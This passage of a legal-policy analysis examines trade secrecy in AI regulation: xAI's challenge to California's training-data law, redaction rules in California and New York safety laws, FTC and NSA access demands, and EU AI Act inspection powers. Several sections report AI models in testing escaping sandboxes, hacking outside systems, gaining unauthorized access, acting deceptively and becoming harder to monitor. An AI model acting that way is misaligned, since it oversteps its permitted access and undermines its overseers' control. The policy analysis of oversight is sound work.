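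xAI objects that pesticide makers were also heavily regulated, yet the Supreme Court protected Monsanto's secrets. This is true only of the middle period, when the law explicitly promised secrecy. For the earlier data, the Court used regulation of the industry as a reason to reject Monsanto's claim. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is therefore closer to Monsanto than xAI allows. It becomes much harder to defend if it means that nobody in a regulated industry can ever expect the government to respect a trade secret.

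Generative AI was also probably not highly regulated in 2023. California argued that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny" even though the technology was new. But companies in almost any new industry that attracts public attention could expect the same. If that were enough to defeat a claim, trade-secret protection would be weakest for the new companies that most rely on it.

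xAI also distinguishes the Oregon law from California's. It says that AB 2013 requires disclosure across the board, with no way to mark information as confidential and no case-by-case judgment about whether the public needs it. A court could therefore accept the Oregon decision and still rule against a broad demand for AI training recipes.

PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations of secrecy. The petition is now listed as *PhRMA v. O'Day* (SCOTUSblog, 2026) because the Oregon official being sued has changed. On June 22, 2026, the Court invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, to give a view on the case. The Court issues about a dozen such invitations a term, out of thousands of petitions (Morgan, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*,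 2026). The invitation shows interest in the case but does not commit the Court to hearing it.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to suspend AB 2013. He first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had a credible fear of legal action because it had posted only a limited summary and wanted to disclose no more, and California would not rule out enforcement.

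The takings claim failed because xAI described the industry in general and said too little about itself. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, and found only that xAI was unlikely to win on the complaint as it stood.

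xAI could try to repair this weakness by describing its secrets more specifically. Courts can receive such details under seal, as they do in ordinary trade-secret lawsuits, so a company does not have to publish a secret in order to defend it. The ruling therefore did not decide whether California could demand a real trade secret without paying for it.

Judge Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. xAI had objected that the law does not define "dataset", but he noted that xAI used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He added that a list of required topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He left open whether AB 2013 covers systems that a company licenses from another developer, because xAI had not said it operated any.

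### The free-speech claim

xAI came closest to winning on free speech. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and it applies to companies and to statements of fact. Courts review laws that compel speech under three main tests. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling public interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, and applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech.

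xAI asked for strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech. It also argued that the law favors certain viewpoints, since it exempts models for security, aviation and defense and aims to expose what California regards as biased data. Sokhansanj finds the argument about exemptions weak. The statute asks developers where their data came from and does not require them to report on bias. Judge Bernal similarly found nothing in it to suggest that legislators wanted to control what models say.

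The judge accepted that a law forcing a company to address the public directly would normally face strict scrutiny. But he followed the Oregon decision, which treats information about a product as commercial speech if it helps people decide whether to buy or use it, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data, but he lacked the evidence to decide whether AB 2013 requires more disclosure than necessary. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood required for a preliminary injunction. xAI could still win the claim with a fuller record.

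xAI argues that the Oregon decision lets states demand almost anything. Customers might like to know how Hermès decides who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs, and a state could call either fact useful to consumers. This is a serious objection, because a government can nearly always say that more information would help buyers. Intermediate scrutiny is supposed to supply the limit by asking whether the state has demanded too much, which is the question Judge Bernal left open.

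California's supporters reply that AB 2013 requires very little. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the required summary to an ingredient label and notes that developers do not have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The group wants the appeals court to apply the lenient Zauderer test. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute at Columbia University also argues for relaxed review, because accurate information about products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. A general summary is more like an ingredient label than a recipe, since food companies list their ingredients without publishing how to make the product.

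The Ninth Circuit could resolve the appeal without settling these questions, because the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. The court heard argument on November 18, 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. Judge Bernal has paused the case in the meantime, and developers still have to post their summaries.

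The appeals court might be more willing to make a developer state when it collected data than to make it name every source. It distinguished between kinds of disclosure in a challenge to California's climate-reporting rules, where it allowed the state to require reports on companies' own emissions and purchased energy but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

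The free-speech claim threatens more laws than the takings claim does. A company can object to compelled speech even if the information is not a trade secret, and compensation would not resolve the objection. Sokhansanj warns that accepting xAI's narrow view of *Zauderer* would cast doubt on other AI transparency laws and on common disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. xAI has already sued over another state's AI law, challenging the Colorado AI Act in April 2026 (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

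### How a legislature could lower the risk

Legislators can avoid much of the takings problem by requiring less disclosure. Musser suggests that they sometimes regulate results instead. For example, a state worried about a biased hiring model could cap the difference in the model's error rates between groups, and the developer could comply without revealing its training data. Such a rule would raise its own legal and technical disputes, since some measures of fairness conflict. A state could also collect sensitive details in confidence and publish only general findings.

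If lawmakers want the power to publish what developers submit, Musser advises them not to promise secrecy. Monsanto lost on its later data because the statute had specified in advance what the EPA could disclose. The Supreme Court wrote that a voluntary exchange on such terms "can hardly be called a taking", provided the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A state could similarly make disclosure a condition of a license to operate a powerful model, and set out from the start which information it might release.

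Some scholars object that such a license would be unconstitutional. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government cannot always make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. A developer could argue that it has no real choice if it must either surrender its secrets or leave the market. Other scholars think the absence of a promise is enough to defeat a takings claim over information that companies submit to the government.

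The Supreme Court's later decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) strengthens the objection. The government argued that raisin growers had accepted a duty to surrender part of their crop by choosing to sell raisins. The Court answered that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for part of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information on their hazards. A state could therefore defend a disclosure condition more easily for a model that might help someone build a weapon than for an ordinary chatbot, and more easily for safety data than for a list of training sources. AB 2013 applies to both kinds of model and does not offer a license in return for disclosure.

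Legislators can also set up a process for compensating companies. In the pesticide scheme, a competitor had to offer compensation to rely on another company's data, and an arbitrator decided the amount if the companies could not agree. The Supreme Court required Monsanto to use that process before bringing its claim for compensation. Musser argues that a similar process for AI would make courts less likely to strike down a whole statute, as the First Circuit did in the tobacco case.

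Arbitration would be harder to arrange for information on a public website. Under the pesticide scheme, the competitor that used the data could be charged, but anyone can read a published training recipe, and the developer may never learn who copied it. The state would probably have to pay, after an arbitrator had estimated what the secret had been worth before it was published.

A state that pays no compensation could still argue that it acted to protect public health or respond to an emergency. Courts have traditionally given governments more freedom in those situations, and Musser thinks the argument might cover some disclosures about safety testing. The argument would be much weaker for AB 2013, which California defends mainly as a way to inform consumers.

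## What American safety laws let developers black out, and what regulators can demand

California and New York avoided most of this dispute when they wrote safety laws for frontier models. Both states make developers publish documents about catastrophic risks but let them black out trade secrets first. No official has to review the redactions. Federal investigators are in a stronger position because they can demand documents in confidence.

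### What developers must publish

Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

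The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a reason. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

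New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
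| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a deficient document | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
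| Who can sue over it | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Power to add publication duties | None given to an agency | A state office may add them |

California's legislators found in SB 53 that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and New York's legislators found nearly the same, though neither group named a company. The new laws may not fix this, because they require summaries of risk assessments rather than the assessments themselves. OpenAI's training-data summary under AB 2013 shows how general a published summary can be. Because New York's law requires detail, its attorney general has a somewhat better argument against a vague framework.

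### Who can check a redaction

Both laws allow a redaction only if it is "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of what it removed, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the full text for five years, but neither law requires it to show that text to anyone.

Large developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months by default, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These submissions are exempt from public-records laws. Before sharing incident reports with other parts of government, California officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, while New York officials may choose whether to consider it.

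The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted summary of the audit. The final act contains neither requirement. It also leaves out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

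California's bill was similarly weakened. An earlier draft required annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Late amendments moved assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

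Neither law provides a procedure for contesting a redaction, but an attorney general could probably challenge one in court. Both laws penalize a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. But an attorney general who sees only a blacked-out passage and a vague explanation has little reason to suspect a violation unless an employee reports it. Researchers and journalists cannot sue over a redaction. Even a successful case might not deter a large company, since California's maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

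### Whether Hattingh's warnings still hold

Hattingh warned about unreviewed redactions in September 2025, when the two laws and similar bills in Michigan and Illinois were still drafts. He argued that even developers who followed the rules honestly could hide facts the public needed to judge a model's safety. Testing methods are the kind of information that qualifies as a trade secret. Less scrupulous developers could also black out embarrassing material that was only arguably secret, because nobody would check the claim.

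The final laws strengthen this worry. Of the four bills, only California's gave officials no right to see the unredacted text, and New York has since dropped that right too. New York also dropped the independent audit in its first version, which might have caught some abuses. Hattingh doubted that auditors would help much with disputed claims, since the developer chooses them and they may lack the expertise to decide what is a trade secret. But an auditor who had read the full document could at least have said whether the public version was misleading. Both laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

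Hattingh's second warning was that if the first AI safety laws protect trade secrets without exception, even where many lives are at risk, developers could later cite those laws in takings claims to show that they reasonably expected secrecy. Hattingh reads the Massachusetts tobacco case as a precedent for this. The court there found that tobacco companies had an expectation of secrecy without any explicit promise, because they had historically been free to keep their ingredients secret.

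This second warning seems weaker when applied to New York's final text than to California's. New York lets its new AI office consider further "reporting or publication requirements", including a duty to send frameworks to the office, so developers there have notice that the rules may tighten. SB 53 has no such clause, but its redaction right covers only documents published under that part of the law and does not guarantee that legislators will never require more.

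Both states may have given developers a firmer expectation that material submitted in confidence will stay secret. If California published risk summaries already submitted under SB 53, developers could compare themselves to Monsanto in the years when pesticide law promised secrecy. The state could more easily change the terms for future submissions.

Hattingh proposed barring developers from withholding a trade secret if the public needs it in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Hattingh also proposed requiring developers to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could reject a claim after hearing the company and considering other ways to disclose the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition for a challenge. California's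 Public Resources Code denies trade-secret protection to some health and safety data.

Neither state adopted either change. Hattingh considers the public-interest exception more important, because it would shape companies' expectations even if nobody enforced it. The review procedure would probably do more to reveal the risks of current models. Without it, the developer would apply the exception to its own documents and would seldom have a reason to decide in favor of disclosure.

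### A safety test that one sentence gives away

Some redactions protect the public as well as the developer. A full account of how a company protects its model's weights would help a thief steal them. A list of prompts that defeated the model's safeguards would help people misuse it until the company fixed the weakness. Hattingh's exception would still allow these redactions, because developers could justify them on grounds of cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The disagreement is therefore about information valuable mainly to competitors.

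A hypothetical developer needs to know whether its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It has been paying biologists to run trials that take months. It then discovers that it can predict the results in an afternoon by planting errors in ordinary laboratory protocols and measuring how many the model finds. The method took two years and many failed attempts to develop, but a competitor that read a one-sentence description of it could build its own version within weeks.

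The developer might write in its public report, "We assessed biological risk using a proprietary test. The model scored below our danger threshold." It would add that it had removed the description of the method to protect a trade secret. This appears to satisfy both laws, but a reader could not tell whether the test measures the right thing. A model might be bad at spotting planted errors but good at guiding a beginner through each step, and outside biologists could raise that objection only if they knew how the test worked.

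The public benefits when competitors copy a good safety test, but not when they copy a method for making a model more profitable. The developer can fairly say that it would have less reason to invest in better tests if competitors could copy them for free. A state could, for example, make competitors pay to use the test, as the pesticide scheme did with safety data.

The developer could also disclose more without revealing the method. It could publish how often the quick test's results matched those of the long trials, and how often the test cleared a model that later proved dangerous in the trials. It could also let independent biologists examine the test under a duty of confidence and publish their conclusion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to describe the involvement of outside evaluators, but not to use any. An attorney general with a right to see the full text could ask for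 these alternatives, which would do little to reduce the developer's lead over its competitors.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can demand unredacted documents from a company. It does this by issuing a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that requires the company to produce documents or testimony before the agency has filed a lawsuit. The company can ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company can argue in court that the request is irrelevant or too burdensome, but it generally cannot withhold a document just because it contains a trade secret.

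On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Unreleased models had hacked websites and taken deceptive or aggressive steps during testing. The FTC had opened its investigation that summer, and a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

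The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency also sent demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, so it needs a connection to consumers. It could compare a company's safety advertising with its internal incident records, or check whether the company ran a test described in its public framework. But it has no general mandate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so a developer's best objection would be that a request goes beyond consumer protection.

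### When officials may reveal a secret

Companies have some assurance when they give documents to federal agencies, because a federal employee who violates the Trade Secrets Act by leaking a secret can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The act doesn't cover state officials, which is one reason the confidentiality rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act matter.

The act allows disclosures that another law authorizes. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* notes that the National Transportation Safety Board may release accident data that include trade secrets, and the EPA may reveal pesticide formulas, but a separate statute restricts the FTC's disclosure of trade secrets. Congress could write an AI law modeled on the Safety Board's, and officials who disclosed trade secrets as it allowed would not be committing a crime.

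Members of the public can also request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential business information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. In 2023, a federal appeals court in Washington held that broad promises of transparency do not remove that protection. An AI company that advertises its openness could therefore expect an agency to keep its submitted test methods secret. The law firm Baker Botts advises companies to get explicit assurances of confidentiality where they can.

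### From voluntary testing to Senator Warner's bill

Regulators usually make demands like the FTC's after something has gone wrong. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, to let federal agencies examine models earlier. The order invites developers to provide their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, runs classified benchmarks for the program, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

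The order expressly disclaims any power to require a license or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A developer can decline to take part without making a legal argument. If it does take part, it consents to the inspection and can negotiate how the agency will handle its secrets.

The administration took a firmer position on incidents in October. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, none of which officials processed. A White House task force then told all AI companies that they must report and fix such incidents (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties.

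The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill (S.5061) from Mark Warner of Virginia, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board would design the tests for deciding which models qualify.

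The bill would not let the NSA block a release, and developers could ignore the security guidance the agency would offer. King & Spalding notes that the bill does not say what happens if the agency fails to finish testing in 21 days, or how to settle a disagreement over the results. The firm also doubts that the bill will pass before the current Congress ends.

A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The bill sets no maximum, but the minimum is small compared with the roughly $41 million a day that Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing. The developer could avoid a penalty by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

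The greater risk to secrecy may come from the outside testers. The bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that supply their computer systems, test unreleased models in a secure NSA facility. Some of those suppliers, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. The bill would require the NSA to limit what researchers publish where necessary to protect proprietary information, but a competitor could learn a lot from testing a model without publishing anything. A developer would have good reason to demand that the NSA exclude direct competitors, just as both sides in the Pickett case had agreed to exclude them as experts.

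### Why secrecy is a weaker objection to inspection

A developer that describes its biology test only to the FTC keeps its lead over competitors unless the description leaks. This makes a takings claim much harder to win, because the economic harm in Monsanto was the loss of that lead. Being forced to address the public was central to xAI's free-speech claim, and a confidential submission does not require that.

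Weights are the hardest case, because a leak would be permanent and very damaging. Under S.5061, the NSA might hold copies of every leading American model, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. That risk is a good reason for strict security, but it does not show that the government has no right to inspect. The bill requires "access" to weights and does not say that a copy must leave the developer's servers, so the agency might be able to test a model where it runs. Developers might also worry that an intelligence agency would use a model's hacking capabilities for its own operations, and a promise of confidentiality would not address that concern.

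Confidentiality also limits what officials can do with what they learn. An FTC investigator who read the full description of the biology test might suspect that it missed the models most useful to beginners. The investigator could question the developer, but would commit a crime by sending the description to outside biologists without legal authority.

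## The EU AI Act's powers to inspect and withdraw models

European officials have powers that California and New York left out of their safety laws. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, they can demand a developer's documents, examine its model from the inside and require it to take the model off the European market. By December 6, 2026, they had publicly used only the power to demand information. Officials must keep a developer's trade secrets confidential, but the Act does not let the developer refuse an inspection to protect them.

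National authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, share enforcement of the Act, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models like GPT and Claude, which perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products.

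| Article | Power | Position on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | National authorities can examine a high-risk system's documents, data and, as a last resort, source code | Little use until the main requirements start in December 2027 |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information about a general-purpose model | Applies; used since August |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate the model itself | Applies; no evaluation announced |
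| 93 | The Commission can request safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Applies; no request announced |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the developer | Applies; no fine announced |

### Source code as a last resort

The Act classifies as high-risk many AI systems that affect sensitive decisions, such as those in hiring, lending or policing. For these systems, Article 74 gives national authorities "full access" to the provider's documentation and the datasets used in development, as far as the authorities' work requires it.

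Source code is harder to get. An authority must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Suppose a hiring program rejects older applicants unusually often. The authority would first study the training data and send the program invented applications that differ only in age. If those tests revealed a bias but not its cause, the authority could ask for the code. DNA-software vendors also argued that testing should come before code review. But the authority would start with far more information than Martell Chubbs had, because it could already see the provider's data and internal documents.

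For now, the first condition is difficult to meet because an authority can hardly claim to need source code to check requirements that do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the requirements for the main group of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A related duty, which makes some organizations assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, starts on the same date, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

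The hiring company's supplier may also have built its program on another developer's model and know little about how that model works. Article 75, as first adopted, lets the national authority ask the AI Office to enforce access to the missing information. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### Inside a general-purpose model

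Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate one of the most powerful models to investigate a "systemic risk" to the EU as a whole, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but the developer cannot veto the evaluation.

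Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, but not access to weights. The European Commission included weights when it set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's investigators can demand the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can have as much access as the developer's employees, and can inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it.

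This is a far more serious inspection than the supervised reading that Cybergenetics offered Corey Pickett's expert. The Commission can require a developer to turn off logs that record what investigators look at. Without the logs, the developer cannot work out what officials suspect and would have more trouble tracing a leak.

Access to the hosting infrastructure could involve companies that the Commission is not investigating. Claude, for example, runs partly on SpaceX's machines, but the regulation requires the model's provider to give access. A developer in Anthropic's position would therefore want a contract that requires its hosting company to admit inspectors.

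The Commission can appoint outside experts to inspect models. It must consider their links with AI developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow suitable security procedures, and the developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. These rules deal better than Senator Warner's bill with the risk that a competitor will be present during an inspection.

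### Withdrawing a model

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request withdrawal whenever the request is necessary and appropriate. A developer could reasonably argue that withdrawal, the harsher measure, should require at least as much evidence.

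*Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation or gives misleading information. For a company with €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

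Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

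A developer might argue that the Commission gave itself this emergency power without authority. The Act required the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines, and neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so its regulation only settles how to do so quickly. Neither argument depends on whether the model contains trade secrets.

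Withdrawing a model from the European market also would not fully shut it down. Anthropic could comply by cutting off its European customers, and Claude would keep running for everyone else. A recall could not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Withdrawal would also do little about an agent that escapes from a test in the United States and attacks a European company over the internet, because the developer may not have been selling that model in Europe.

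### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Commission still says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It sent its first formal demands, headed "Simple request for information", on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

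Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Some of them had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires. The Commission can send a second request to a company that does not answer, and fine it if it ignores that one too.

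European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Reporters had asked about OpenAI's agents, one of which had escaped its testing environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

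By October 9, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk writes that the Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

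The companies may have a better defense than secrecy, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the answer. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that a model that breaks into other companies' computers is no longer merely in a test, or that the incident shows weaknesses in how the developer manages the models it already sells.

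*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and could open formal investigations that month. In November, a group of civil society organizations, researchers and members of the European Parliament had urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The group also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, such as how much computing power they use. Without that capacity, the Commission would have to rely heavily on the companies' answers, even though it has the right to check them.

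### Whether secrecy can stall an inspection

Before enforcement began, Ian Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argued in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78, which protects confidential information, could let companies obstruct regulators simply by asserting confidentiality. Gauci predicted that developers would redact documents or decline to hand them over, and that authorities would have to go to court to see relevant material.

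The wording of Article 78 gives little support to this reading. The article requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they have "obtained" in their work. It therefore limits what officials do with a secret after they receive it, but does not give the developer a reason to withhold the secret from them. The article also lists "the effective implementation of this Regulation", including inspections, investigations and audits, among the interests that confidentiality must protect. Gauci quotes Article 78 as providing that protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". Those words are not in the article, but they fairly summarise its purpose and count against his own argument.

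Gauci's argument is stronger when it relies on a different passage, which limits authorities to data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. A developer could accept that the AI Office may inspect its model but still argue that the office doesn't need the weights. That dispute would be about the scope of a particular request, and the developer would risk a fine if it refused access and lost.

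The implementing regulation also addresses Gauci's complaint that companies need little evidence to claim a trade secret. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim and describe what it has redacted. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must give a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

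Hattingh wanted California to adopt a similar review of redactions. The European procedure is narrower, because the Commission wrote it mainly to decide what an accused developer may see in the investigation file. If Hugging Face gave the Commission confidential records of the attack by OpenAI's agent, OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full records under strict conditions, much as they would under an American protective order. OpenAI's employees would see a redacted version. It is less clear that the Commission could use the procedure to publish a developer's test methods. The procedure does not cover national investigations of high-risk systems.

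Companies can still delay even when they have no valid legal claim. Before the formal requests, many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data or none, according to Euractiv. A company can also answer the first request vaguely and wait for a second. How long such delays last depends on how quickly the Commission responds, and amending Article 78 would do little to prevent them.

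### The credit-score ruling

On February 27, 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice rejected a company's attempt to judge its own secrecy claim. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had produced the assessment, relying on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and refused to explain fully.

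The Court held that the company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. The company must also explain its decision in a way the customer can understand, so sending CK only a complicated formula would not have been enough.

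The European ruling does not guarantee that a customer will see the formula, but it requires someone independent of the company to examine it before the customer is refused. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis neither saw the formula behind his risk score nor had anyone independent examine it for him.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that the AI Office should use the same approach under the AI Act. A developer would have to prove that specific information is a trade secret and that secrecy is necessary. The AI Office would then give a reasoned decision, which a court could review. Even if the developer won, it would have to publish a useful general account. Margoni and King read Article 78 as limiting what authorities pass on without reducing the developer's duty to disclose.

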